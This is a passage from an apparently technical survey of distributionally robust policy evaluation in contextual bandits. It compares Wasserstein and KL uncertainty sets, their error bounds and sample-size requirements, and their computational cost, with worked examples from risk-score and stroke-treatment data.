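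Pooling patients this way helps because the inner maximum puts more weight on contexts whose costs the analyst has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 contexts all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the log has ten patients in each. Without pooling, about 13 contexts will show a failure rate of 40% or more by chance. The worst case will then move patients toward those 13, and the bound will be too high.

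*Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2024) uses two estimates of the outcome distribution, one from a model with a fixed form, such as a straight line, and one from a local method that averages nearby records. The local method does well where the log has many records but becomes unstable far from them. The fixed-form model extrapolates more steadily but may have the wrong shape. The paper's uncertainty set contains only the outcome distributions that lie within a chosen Wasserstein distance of both estimates.

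At score 3, a local method might predict a cost of 4 and the straight line might predict 5.4. If the analyst allows an unsquared distance of 6 from the first prediction and 4 from the second, the highest expected cost among distributions in both sets is 9.4. This bound covers the true cost of 9 only because the analyst chose radii large enough to make up for two poor predictions.

A smoothness assumption limits how fast costs can change. If the expected cost $\mu(x,a)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then at an unlogged context $\zeta$

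$$\mu(\zeta,a)\le\min_{x\ \text{in the log}}\big(\mu(x,a)+L\,|\zeta-x|\big).$$

Using the right-hand side as the cost gives a valid bound if $L$ is large enough. An analyst can use the log to show that a proposed $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough. In the example, the steepest rise between logged scores is 3. An analyst who took that as $L$ would get a bound of 2.0, but this $L$ is too small because the cost rises by 5 between scores 2 and 3.

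### Robust regression under covariate shift

*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds an outcome model that relies less on the log where the log has few relevant records. Training is a game in which one player predicts costs and an adversary chooses the distribution of costs in each context and action to make the predictions as poor as possible in the new environment. The adversary's choice must match certain averages from the log, such as the average squared cost.

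The analyst supplies a default prediction $\mu_0$ with variance $\sigma_0^2$. Let $W(x,a)$ be the frequency of a context-action pair in the log divided by its frequency in the new environment under the new policy. The predicted cost is then a weighted average,

$$\hat\mu(x,a)=\frac{\sigma_0^{-2}\mu_0+2W(x,a)\,\theta\,g(x,a)}{\sigma_0^{-2}+2W(x,a)\,\theta},$$

where the method learns the linear prediction $g$ and the number $\theta$ from the log. If $\sigma_0^2=1$ and $2\theta=1$, a pair that is equally common in both environments gets half its prediction from the log. If the pair is ten times rarer in the log, that share falls to 9%. If the log cannot contain the pair, $W$ is zero and the prediction is simply $\mu_0$.

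The method therefore does not discover what score 3 costs. It returns the analyst's default there, and the error bound makes this explicit. If the log covers a share $m$ of the new environment, the expected squared error is at most

$$m\,C\,(\text{error on logged data}+\text{sampling terms})+(1-m)\,H.$$

Here $C$ limits how much more common a covered pair can be in the new environment than in the log, and $H$ limits the mean squared error of the default prediction.

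Guo and colleagues define $H$ over the whole new environment, but the last term is reliable only if the limit also holds among the uncovered patients. In the risk-score example, a default prediction of 1 has a mean squared error of 8.6 over the new environment. With $m=0.9$, the last term would be 0.86, but the patients at score 3, who make up a tenth of the population, each have a squared error of 64 and so contribute 6.4 to the mean.

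Robust regression also needs the context distribution of one new environment, and it limits the estimation error in that environment. A Wasserstein set instead contains many environments, each with its own $W$ and therefore its own fitted costs. A hospital that already has its new patient list could use robust regression without a context uncertainty set.

Guo and colleagues tested the method in 1,260 simulated conditions built from nine classification datasets. Estimators based on robust regression had the lowest error in 78% of conditions when the context frequencies were known and in 68% when they were estimated. With estimated frequencies, the version that corrected for the context shift was best in 161 conditions, a version that ignored the shift in 690, and estimators based on an ordinary outcome model in 265. Estimating the frequencies often seems to have added more error than the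 correction removed.

These simulations created context shifts by reweighting the original data with positive weights. They show how the method handles contexts that are rare in the log, but they provide little evidence about contexts absent from the training population.

### Missing from the sample or from the population

In their theory, Shen and colleagues avoid extrapolation by assuming that every context on a known list has some minimum probability in the training population. Together with overlap, this gives every context-action pair a probability of at least $p_* > 0$. A large enough log will then contain many examples of every pair, so the analyst can estimate each cost directly.

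If the true training distribution makes all 9,936 listed contexts equally likely, every mix of those contexts is absolutely continuous with respect to it. The objection that KL sets exclude unseen contexts therefore applies only to a KL set centred on the sample. A KL set centred on the population contains all these mixes once its radius reaches $\log 9{,}936$, about 9.2, but its bound is then the highest expected cost of any single context.

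Shen and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers contexts that the sample misses, but not contexts that are new to the population. For a new context, $p_*$ would be zero and the guarantee would require an infinitely large logged dataset.

Even for contexts missed by chance, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the proof requires a log so large that, with high probability, it contains every context and action many times.

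### The error bound and its proof

Let $V$ be the true worst-case value of a policy and $\hat V$ the value computed from the log. Write $|\mathcal X|$, $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\Xi|$ for the numbers of contexts, actions and outcomes, and $M$ for the highest possible cost. Shen and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat V-V|\le\frac{M}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sqrt{|\mathcal X|}+\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}+\sqrt{2|\Xi|/p_*}+2\sqrt{\ell/p_*}\Big),\qquad \ell=\log\frac{4|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|}{\delta},$$

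provided that

$$n\ge\frac{2\ell}{p_*^2}.$$

The first two terms come from estimating how common each context is. The other two come from estimating the costs.

The proof compares the true and estimated duals at the same $\lambda$. Suppose the estimated value is higher. The estimated dual at the $\lambda$ that minimizes the true dual is at least as high as its own minimum, so using that $\lambda$ in both duals gives an upper bound on the gap. The $\varepsilon_x\lambda$ terms then cancel, and the remaining difference has one part from the context frequencies and one from the costs.

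The inner maximum is at least 0 because leaving a patient in place incurs no transport penalty, and at most $M$ because transport only subtracts from the cost. The error from estimating the context frequencies is therefore at most $M$ times the sum of their absolute errors. The expected absolute error for a context with probability $p_i$ is at most $\sqrt{p_i/n}$, and these add up to at most $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|/n}$. A concentration inequality then converts this bound on the expected sum into one that holds with high probability.

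The same argument applies to the costs within each context-action pair, with outcomes in place of contexts. The error now depends on how many records the pair has. The sample-size condition ensures that, with high probability, every pair has at least half its expected number of records, $n\,p_*/2$. The error in the second step of the calculation is then at most the largest error among the pairs.

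The radius doesn't appear in the result because the limits of 0 and $M$ hold for every $\lambda$.

### How large the log must be

The stroke data had 9,936 distinct contexts before binning, two treatments and a logging probability of 0.5. The most favourable case for the theorem is that all contexts are equally common, which gives $p_*=1/19{,}872$. For a failure probability of 5%, the condition becomes

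$$n\ge 2\log(1{,}589{,}760)\cdot 19{,}872^2\approx 1.1\times10^{10}.$$

The theorem therefore requires about 11 billion records, but the reduced training set had 4,340 patients. Rarer contexts would raise the requirement further, to about 110 trillion records for a context with a probability of one in a million.

Most of this requirement comes from one step in the proof. To show that each pair has at least half its expected records, Shen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for rare events and puts $p_*^2$ in the denominator. The multiplicative Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for counts of rare events, needs only

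$$n\ge\frac{8\ell}{p_*},$$

or about 2.3 million records here. The rest of the proof stays the same.

Even with that improvement, the error bound is too loose to be useful for a log of this size. At 4,340 records, the term $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|/n}$ alone is about 1.5, so the theorem allows an error larger than the highest possible cost, $M$. The stroke cost has at most ten values, from 0 to 9. With $|\Xi|=10$, the whole bound falls below $M$ at about 3.2 million records and reaches a tenth of $M$ at about 320 million.

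Grouping contexts greatly reduces the number of records required. With 100 equally likely contexts, the original condition requires about 770,000 records and the improved one about 15,500. However, the theorem then assumes that all patients in a group have the same cost distribution. It also assumes that the analyst estimates each group's costs only from that group's records, so it does not cover the decision trees in the stroke study, which pool patients across contexts.

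The theorem limits the worst error over every environment that meets its assumptions, so the actual error in the estimates from the stroke data may be far smaller. But an analyst cannot cite the theorem as evidence that a bound estimated from 4,340 patients is accurate.

### Comparison with the bounds for KL sets

Mu and colleagues also use separate sets for contexts and costs, and their theorem has nearly the same sample condition. For the stroke setting, it would require about 10.7 billion records. Above that size, their error has the form

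$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n\,\log(2|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The constant $c$ increases as the cost radius $\varepsilon_c$ shrinks. Shen and colleagues report the error as proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon_c}$, while the constant in Mu and colleagues' own theorem has $\varepsilon_c^2$ in its denominator. The constant also grows exponentially as the smallest permitted $\lambda$ approaches zero.

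Shen and colleagues say their Wasserstein error bound is better for small shifts because it does not depend on the radius. For example, if the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ as the log grows, they say the KL error bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, while the Wasserstein bound keeps its $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

With the squared radius in Mu and colleagues' constant and the smallest permitted $\lambda$ held fixed, the KL error bound would grow with the size of the log instead of shrinking. Either way, the KL theorem is weak at small radii, but this does not show that the worst-case value over a small KL set is hard to estimate. As the radius goes to zero, that value becomes the ordinary mean, which is the easiest case. The dual has the term $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}(e^{Y/\lambda})$, and a small radius usually makes the best $\lambda$ large. A proof will give a poor bound if it multiplies the error in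 the logarithm by $\lambda$ without using the fact that $e^{Y/\lambda}$ hardly varies when $\lambda$ is large. The error in the mean of $e^{Y/\lambda}$ then shrinks like $1/\lambda$, which cancels the factor of $\lambda$.

Blanchet and colleagues confirm that KL sets do not have this problem in general by proving a regret bound that is the same at every radius. Their proof uses the fact that, at any radius, the KL worst-case value changes by no more than the largest change in any quantile of the cost distribution. Estimating the cumulative distribution of costs from a log of size $n$ gives an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. If the density of costs is at least $b$ everywhere, the error in the quantiles is at most $1/b$ times the error in the cumulative distribution.

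The bound therefore depends on $b$ instead of the radius, and a small $b$ can make it very weak. KL sets need some such condition because the worst case can depend heavily on rare costs. Suppose a treatment fails for one patient in a thousand, each failure has a cost of 1, and the log has 500 patients who received the treatment. The log has a 61% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, the KL estimate is 0 at every radius, while the true KL worst-case failure rate at a radius of 0.05 is about 2.3%.

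The Wasserstein worst case is much less sensitive to the same gap. At a cost radius of 0.05, the worst-case failure rate is 5.1% when the failure rate is 0.1%, and 5.0% when estimated from a log with no failures. It is less sensitive because the analyst must specify that failure is possible and costs 1, while the KL estimate uses only the costs in the log.

The next table compares the three guarantees.

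| Guarantee | Effect of a smaller radius | Effect of more contexts | Main extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, separate sets | None | Larger error through $\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal X\rvert/n}$ and $p_*$ | Known list of possible outcomes |
| KL, separate sets | Larger error bound | Larger error through $p_*$ | Known context distribution |
| KL, joint set | None | No direct effect | Minimum density or probability $b$ for every cost |

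Mu and colleagues' bound has no $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|/n}$ term because they assume the analyst knows how common each context is. The extra term in Shen and colleagues' bound seems to come from estimating these frequencies. They attribute it to the Wasserstein distance's dependence on geometry, but in their proof they add up the errors in the frequencies without regard to how far apart the contexts are, so the geometry plays no part in that term.

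A more substantial advantage of the joint KL set is that its dual needs only one average over the patients' own costs. Importance weights can estimate that average without the expected cost in any particular context. The Wasserstein method depends on what each patient would cost after moving to another context, so it requires separate cost estimates for different contexts, which is why $p_*$ enters the bound.

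### Continuous contexts and high dimension

With continuous contexts, no single context has positive probability, so $p_*$ is zero and Shen and colleagues' theorem does not apply. The analyst can still centre the Wasserstein set on the logged data, but a sample covers a high-dimensional space very slowly as it grows.

Suppose each patient has ten measurements, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and distributed uniformly. Balls of radius 0.37 around each of 4,340 records cover at most about half of the space, so at least about half of the population lies 0.37 or more from the nearest record. The Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population is therefore at least about half of $0.37^2$, or 0.07 in squared units. To cover the same share of the space with balls of half the radius, the hospital would need $2^{10}$ times as many records, or about 4.4 million.

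More generally, in $d$ dimensions the distance to the nearest record shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. This is a serious problem if the set around the sample must contain the new environment. The square root of the squared-distance Wasserstein measure obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the sample to the new environment is at most the distance from the sample to the population plus the distance from the population to the new environment. In the ten-measurement example, the sample is at least 0.26 from the population. If the new environment could be 0.2 from the population, the squared radius would have to rise from 0.04 to at least $(0.26 + 0.2)^2 \approx 0.21$ to guarantee that the set includes it.

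Wang, Chen and Wang note the same practical difficulty. They cite Lee and Raginsky's finding that robust methods can perform reliably with limited data if the uncertainty set is comprehensive enough, but warn that a set this large may be too conservative.

An analyst who only wants the worst-case value can avoid the enlarged set. The aim is then to estimate the value of a set centred on the population, and this is much easier when the costs are known. For a policy with expected cost $f$, define

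$$h_\lambda(x)=\sup_\zeta\big(f(\zeta)-\lambda\|x-\zeta\|^2\big).$$

The dual depends on the population only through the mean of $h_\lambda(X)$. The sample mean has to be accurate at every $\lambda$, because the analyst does not know in advance which $\lambda$ is best.

Raising $\lambda$ makes every move more expensive, so it lowers $h_\lambda(x)$ or leaves it unchanged for every patient at once. The functions are therefore all in order, with none crossing another. This makes estimating all of their means about as easy as estimating one cumulative distribution function. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest error in an estimated distribution function, the expected error in the worst-case value is at most

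$$f_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}.$$

The limit does not depend on the number of dimensions or the radius. With 4,340 records and expected costs between 0 and 1, it is about 0.019. The argument also works for a finite list of contexts, where it replaces Shen and colleagues' term of 1.5 for the stroke data. The estimate tends to be slightly too low because the analyst minimises over $\lambda$ on the same sample, so a cautious analyst would add a margin for sampling error.

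The dimension problem returns when the costs are unknown. Suppose the costs change smoothly and the analyst estimates the cost at $x$ by averaging records within a distance $r$. A larger $r$ includes patients who are less similar, which adds an error proportional to $r$. A smaller $r$ leaves on the order of $n r^d$ records to average, which adds random error of order $1/\sqrt{n r^d}$. Choosing $r$ to balance these errors gives a total error of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. With ten measurements ($d = 10$), halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many records.

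A parametric model, which has a fixed number of parameters, can learn much faster if its form is right. Wang, Chen and Wang prove finite-sample bounds for two local methods, kernel averaging and nearest neighbours, when the new context may come from a shifted distribution. Depending on the size of the shift, these bounds can be better or worse than the bound for a parametric model.

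## The cost of computing worst-case values

After estimating the costs, an analyst computes the bound by minimising a dual over $\lambda$. For a KL set, this takes little more work than computing an average. For a Wasserstein set, every trial value of $\lambda$ requires a search, for each logged context, over the points it could be moved to.

### KL sets and small values of λ

The joint KL estimate requires one exponential per record at each trial value of $\lambda$. With 4,340 records, 50 Newton steps take 217,000 exponentials, which a computer evaluates in a fraction of a second. Separate KL sets require one minimisation for each context-action pair and one more for the contexts. With 9,936 contexts and two treatments, that is 19,873 small problems, which still take little computation.

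Policy learning adds the policy's parameters $\theta$ to the minimisation, and with a very large log it is convenient to update them from a few records at a time. The dual contains the logarithm of an average, however, and the logarithm of an average over a few records is too low in expectation. An extra variable $\nu$ removes the logarithm:

$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big(e^{f/\lambda}\big)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu-\lambda+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\big(e^{(f-\nu)/\lambda}\big)\Big\}.$$

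The right side is an average over records with no further function applied to it, so the gradient at one randomly drawn record is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) gives this form for general divergences. It also describes methods that add a probability variable for each record and alternate between updating the decision and updating these probabilities.

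Shen and colleagues, citing Namkoong and Duchi (2016), warn that stochastic gradient descent generally fails on KL problems because the variance of the gradients explodes as $\lambda$ approaches zero. This is because the formula above divides by $\lambda$ inside an exponential. If $\nu$ is too low by 0.5, every exponential is too large by a factor of $e^{0.5/\lambda}$. That factor is 1.1 at $\lambda=5.33$, the best value in the risk-score example at a radius of 0.049. It is 148 at $\lambda=0.1$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ at $\lambda=0.01$.

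Small values of $\lambda$ correspond to large radii, so the problem is worst when the analyst wants the most protection. But it arises only from sampling a few records at a time, which is unnecessary for a log of a few thousand patients. Shen and colleagues computed their KL bounds by ordinary gradient descent on the whole training set.

### The Wasserstein problem as a linear program

With a finite list of contexts, the worst case over a Wasserstein set is a linear program. Its variables are the entries of the coupling $\sigma(x,\zeta)$, written as a table. For a fixed policy with expected cost $f$, the program is

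$$\max_{\sigma\ge0}\ \sum_{x,\zeta}\sigma(x,\zeta)f(\zeta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\zeta\sigma(x,\zeta)=\hat P(x)\ \text{for every }x,\qquad \sum_{x,\zeta}\sigma(x,\zeta)(x-\zeta)^2\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat P(x)$ is the share of logged patients with context $x$. The first constraint makes the plan start from the logged patients, and the second keeps its transport cost within the radius.

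A table for 9,936 contexts has $9{,}936^2$ entries, or about 98.7 million. Shen and colleagues report roughly $10^8$ variables for the closely related program that computes the Wasserstein distance between two parts of their training data, and they found that program too large to solve in full.

The analyst can delete some of these variables without changing the answer. A context with no logged patients has no probability to move, so every variable in its row is zero. With 4,340 patients, at most 4,340 rows remain, or 43 million variables. In the distance program, the destinations are also a sample, so empty columns can be deleted too. If each half of the training data has 2,170 patients, at most 4.7 million variables remain.

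Deleting destinations from the worst-case program changes the answer. Shen and colleagues let probability move only to contexts observed in the training set, which they note gives a lower bound on the full worst-case value. In the risk-score example with a radius of 0.3, removing score 3 as a destination lowers the bound from 2.4 to 2.0. The restriction also excludes the unlogged contexts that a Wasserstein set is meant to include.

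An analyst can also compute the exact value without a linear-programming solver. For a fixed policy, the dual is a convex function of $\lambda$ alone, and its slope is the radius minus the average squared distance to the best destinations. If the slope is positive, $\lambda$ is too high, so the analyst can repeatedly halve the search range, checking every destination for every logged context each time. Thirty halvings shrink the range by a factor of a billion and take about 1.3 billion simple calculations, which a laptop can do in well under a minute.

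So 9,936 contexts are not a serious obstacle to evaluating one policy, but the difficulty grows with the list of destinations. The stroke data have seven context variables. If the analyst allowed every combination of them, with 80 possible ages and 200 possible blood pressures, the list would contain about 1.5 million contexts. Each trial of $\lambda$ would then require 6.7 billion comparisons, and a learner would have to repeat the search as the policy changed.

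### Continuous contexts

If contexts are continuous, nobody can check every destination. The inner maximum is still tractable when the costs have a suitable shape.

One such shape is the maximum of a few functions that are each concave in the uncertain quantity. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, assume costs of this kind. In their example, a shop orders a quantity $q$ before it sees a demand index $z$, and its loss is

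$$\max\{q^2-3q,\ q+q^2-4z^2\}.$$

Both pieces are concave in $z$, and subtracting the transport penalty keeps them concave. A local search therefore finds the best destination for each piece, and the larger of the two values is the inner maximum.

A large $\lambda$ can also make the problem tractable. Suppose the risk score could be any real number and the cost remained $x^2$. The inner maximum is then over $\zeta^2-\lambda(x-\zeta)^2$, which is concave in $\zeta$ whenever $\lambda>1$ and has its peak at $\zeta=\lambda x/(\lambda-1)$. Putting this into the dual gives a worst-case value of

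$$\big(\sqrt{1.1}+\sqrt\varepsilon\big)^2,$$

where 1.1 is the expected cost under $P$. At a radius of 0.3, this is 2.55, slightly above the 2.4 for whole-number scores because there are more places to move patients to.

In this example, the best $\lambda$ is $1+\sqrt{1.1/\varepsilon}$, which rises as the radius shrinks. *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) proves more generally that if the radius is small enough, $\lambda$ stays above a threshold and the stochastic gradients have finite second moments.

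Bandit problems often lack this structure. The cost at a destination $\zeta$ is $\sum_a\pi(a\mid\zeta)\,m(\zeta,a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $m$ is the fitted cost model. Şen and colleagues note that the expected cost could be almost any function of the context, and that maximising such a function is hard. If either the policy or the cost model is a neural network, the function can have many local peaks. A search that stops at a peak below the highest one underestimates the inner maximum, so the computed value may no longer be an upper bound.

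Decision trees are an exception because a tree's prediction is constant within each leaf, and each leaf covers a box of contexts. For a policy that ignores the context, such as a coin flip between two treatments, two trees with 16 leaves each divide the contexts into at most 256 boxes. The best destination is the nearest point of one of those boxes, so the analyst needs to check at most 256 candidates, even if age and blood pressure are continuous.

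### Smoothing the maximum

Shen and colleagues replace the inner maximum with a log-sum-exp function. For a smoothing parameter $\eta>0$, their smoothed dual is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\varepsilon\lambda+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big(\frac1\eta\log\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{\zeta\in\mathcal X}e^{\eta(f(\zeta)-\lambda(x-\zeta)^2)}\Big)\Big\}.$$

For large $\eta$, the largest exponential dominates the sum, so the expression is close to the maximum. The expression also changes smoothly with $\lambda$ and the policy, whereas the maximum has a kink wherever the best destination switches.

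The error has only one direction. The average of the exponentials is at most the largest of them, and at least the largest divided by $|\mathcal X|$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\max-\frac{\log|\mathcal X|}{\eta}\ \le\ \text{smoothed value}\ \le\ \max .$$

Smoothing therefore lowers the worst-case value by up to $\log|\mathcal X|/\eta$, so the result may no longer be an upper bound on the cost in every environment in the set. The table shows the effect in the risk-score example at a radius of 0.3, where the exact value is 2.4 and the true cost in the new environment is 2.0.

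| $\eta$ | Smoothed value | Smoothed value plus $\log 4/\eta$ | Exact dual at the same $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.67 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 2.44 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 2.42 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

At $\eta=1$, the smoothed value is well below the true cost. The last two columns show two ways to restore the guarantee. The analyst can add back the largest possible error, or compute the exact inner maximum once at the $\lambda$ obtained from the smoothed problem. The second method works because the exact dual is a valid upper bound at every $\lambda$, even a slightly suboptimal one. With 4,340 patients and 9,936 contexts, this method takes a single pass over 43 million pairs.

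Shen and colleagues also smooth the inner maximum in the cost step, which can lower the worst-case costs by up to $\log|\Xi|/\eta$, where $|\Xi|$ is the number of possible outcomes. Their error bound for the two-step method includes only the $\log|\mathcal X|/\eta$ term, so anyone correcting the result should add both terms.

Smoothing widens the range that might contain the best $\lambda$, too. For the exact dual, the search could stop at $f_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The same argument gives $(f_{\max}+\log|\mathcal X|/\eta)/\varepsilon$ for the smoothed dual, although Shen and colleagues keep the original limit. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) derives a comparable limit for another smoothed Wasserstein problem,

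$$\lambda\le\frac{2\|f\|_\infty}{\rho-L_c\sigma^2d},$$

where $\rho$ is the radius, $\|f\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute cost, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the smoothing noise, $d$ is the dimension and $L_c$ is a constant of the ground cost. The limit holds only if $\rho$ exceeds $L_c\sigma^2d$. The noise itself moves probability, so the radius must be large enough to leave room for it.

### Sinkhorn uncertainty sets

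The smoothed dual is the dual of a penalised problem, which maximises the expected cost minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence between the transport plan and a reference plan that sends every patient to a uniformly random context. The penalty leaves the Wasserstein set unchanged but lowers the objective value of plans that concentrate on a few destinations.

A Sinkhorn set instead adds the entropy term to the distance and so changes which distributions lie in the set. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) minimises the dual

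$$\lambda\bar\rho+\lambda\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\Big(\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_{x,\tau}}\big(e^{f(z)/(\lambda\tau)}\big)\Big)$$

over $\lambda\ge0$. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the entropy term, $Q_{x,\tau}$ is a distribution of destinations that favours points near $x$, and $\bar\rho$ is an adjusted radius.

In this formula, $\lambda$ appears inside the exponential, as it does in the KL dual, so the amount of smoothing changes during the search. In the method of Shen and colleagues, $\eta$ stays fixed, and the exponent remains bounded as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The Sinkhorn value is the exact worst case over its own set, so it is an upper bound for every environment in that set. The smoothed value approximates from below the worst case over a Wasserstein set.

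### The stochastic gradient algorithm

Even the smoothed dual sums over every destination. Shen and colleagues avoid the full sum by drawing a few destinations at random. Before the algorithm starts, the analyst computes the worst-case cost $\hat m(x,a)$ of every context-action pair. Write $\ell(\theta,\zeta)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid\zeta)\hat m(\zeta,a)$ for the cost of the policy with parameters $\theta$ at context $\zeta$. Each step then runs as follows:

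1. Draw one context $x$ from the log and $m$ destinations $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_m$ uniformly from the list of contexts.
2. Give each destination the weight $g_j=\exp\big(\eta(\ell(\theta,\zeta_j)-\lambda(x-\zeta_j)^2)\big)$, which is large if the destination is costly and close to $x$.
3. Compute the two gradients
$$G_\theta=\frac{\sum_jg_j\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,\zeta_j)}{\sum_jg_j},\qquad G_\lambda=\varepsilon_x-\frac{\sum_jg_j(x-\zeta_j)^2}{\sum_jg_j}.$$
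4. Subtract a small multiple of $G_\theta$ from $\theta$ and of $G_\lambda$ from $\lambda$. If this takes $\theta$ outside the permitted range, move it to the nearest permitted value, and if $\lambda$ becomes negative, set it to zero.

The update to $\theta$ lowers the policy's cost mainly at the destinations with the largest weights. The update to $\lambda$ enforces the radius on average. If the heavily weighted destinations are further away than the radius allows, $G_\lambda$ is negative and $\lambda$ rises, which raises the penalty on distant moves at the next step. To evaluate a fixed policy, the analyst updates only $\lambda$.

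In the risk-score example with $x=2$, $\lambda=3$ and $\eta=1$, the draw might produce scores 1 and 3. Their weights are $e^{-2}$ and $e^{6}$, so score 3 has almost all the weight. Its squared distance from 2 is 1, and with a radius of 0.3 the gradient $G_\lambda$ is about −0.7. A step size of 0.1 raises $\lambda$ to 3.07.

The gradients are biased because the smoothed dual takes the logarithm of an average over destinations. With few draws, the logarithm of the sampled average tends to be too low. For the same $x$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, the full average over the four scores gives 4.74, while one draw gives −1 on average and two draws give 2.25.

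The same bias affects the gradients and can be severe. With a single draw ($m=1$), the weight cancels out of both ratios, so the algorithm lowers the policy's cost at a uniformly random context, whatever the worst case is. More draws shrink the bias.

The smoothed dual has a separate logarithm for every starting context. The extra variable $\nu$ that removed the logarithm from the KL dual could remove these too, but each context would need its own $\nu$, up to 4,340 in the stroke data.

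### How many evaluations the methods need

Shen and colleagues measure computation in queries, each of which evaluates the cost and its gradient at one destination. Here $\delta$ is the desired accuracy, not the failure probability it stood for in the error bounds. The table gives the order of growth, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Problem | Steps | Queries per step | Total |
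|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | Convex, one starting context | $\delta^{-2}$ | $\lvert\mathcal X\rvert$ | $\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\delta^{-2}$ |
| Smoothed maximum | Convex, one starting context | $\delta^{-1}$ | $\lvert\mathcal X\rvert$ | $\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\delta^{-1}$ |
| Stochastic algorithm | Convex | $\delta^{-2}$ | $\delta^{-1}$ | $\delta^{-3}$ |
| Stochastic algorithm | Non-convex | $\delta^{-4}$ | $\delta^{-2}$ | $\delta^{-6}$ |

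Smoothing reduces the number of steps because a gradient method can take larger steps on a function without kinks. To keep the smoothing error within $\delta$, $\eta$ has to grow like $\log|\mathcal X|/\delta$. In the non-convex case, the algorithm finds only a near-stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero, which may not be the best policy.

The first two rows assume that the nominal distribution puts all its probability on one context, as if every logged patient were identical. The exact-maximum count also holds for a real log, because the learner can draw one patient at a time and search all destinations for that patient, which gives an unbiased subgradient. The reduction from smoothing is harder to carry over, because ordinary stochastic gradient steps again need on the order of $\delta^{-2}$ iterations once the learner draws patients at random.

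With 9,936 contexts and $\delta=0.01$, the four totals are roughly $10^8$, $10^6$, $10^6$ and $10^{12}$. By these counts, the stochastic algorithm needs fewer queries than the exact maximum in convex problems when there are more than $1/\delta$ contexts (here, 100). In non-convex problems, it needs far more queries than seem justified for a list of this size.

Convexity depends on how the policy is parameterized. In the stroke study, the parameters are themselves treatment probabilities, so the cost is linear in them and the problem is convex. With a neural-network policy, the problem would usually be non-convex.

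### Whether the support size matters

Shen and colleagues describe the stochastic algorithm's query count as independent of the size of the support. Neither $\delta^{-3}$ nor $\delta^{-6}$ contains $|\mathcal X|$, but both rates hold for a fixed $\eta$. The proof uses a bound of $e^{4\eta M}$ on the variance of the exponential weights, where $M$ is the highest cost.

If the analyst wants the answer to the original Wasserstein problem, $\eta$ has to grow like $\log|\mathcal X|/\delta$. The limit then becomes

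$$e^{4M\log|\mathcal X|/\delta}=|\mathcal X|^{4M/\delta}.$$

For 9,936 contexts, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this upper bound is about $10^{160}$. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for approximating the exact worst case, though the algorithm could still be fast.

A simple case shows that the support size can matter in practice. Suppose one context out of 9,936 has a cost of 1, all the others have a cost of 0, and $\lambda=0$, so there is no penalty for moving. The exact maximum is 1. With $\eta=5$, the smoothed maximum is 0.003, because it averages over all the contexts and only one has a nonzero cost. With $\eta=20$ it is 0.54, and with $\eta=92$ it is 0.90.

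A fixed $\eta$ thus keeps the computation small by giving little weight to isolated bad contexts. With a large $\eta$, the algorithm's random draws have to include the bad context. One hundred draws miss it 99% of the time, and an even chance of finding it takes nearly 6,900.

Costs predicted by decision trees are much easier to handle, since many contexts share each predicted cost. If 5% of the contexts fall in the worst leaf, 100 draws miss it only 0.6% of the time. The worst leaf must also be close enough to the starting context for its higher cost to outweigh the penalty for distance, so many uniform draws are wasted when the radius is small. Shen and colleagues do not report the $\eta$ or the number of draws they used for the stroke data, so it is hard to tell how far their computed values are from the exact ones.

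### Multilevel sampling

Drawing more destinations at every step reduces the bias but requires more computation per step. Şen and colleagues use multilevel Monte Carlo to get the low bias of many draws while usually making only a few.

Let $V_k$ be the average value of an estimate based on $2^k$ draws. In the example with $x=2$, $V_0$ is −1, $V_1$ is 2.25, and the sequence approaches 4.74. The estimate with the most draws is a sum of corrections:

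$$V_K=V_0+(V_1-V_0)+(V_2-V_1)+\dots+(V_K-V_{K-1}).$$

The method computes only one term, picking its level $k$ at random with probability $q_k$, and divides that term by $q_k$ so that the result equals $V_K$ on average. It picks high levels rarely because they take more computation. It estimates a correction as the difference between the estimate from all $2^k$ draws and the average of the estimates from the two halves of those draws. Both use the same draws, so their random errors mostly cancel.

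In the robust bandit problem, the learner samples at three nested levels, drawing a logged context, then a destination, then costs at that destination. Shen and colleagues use only two levels because they compute the worst-case costs beforehand. Şen and colleagues can sample costs directly because, in their setting, a cost shift adds only a constant.

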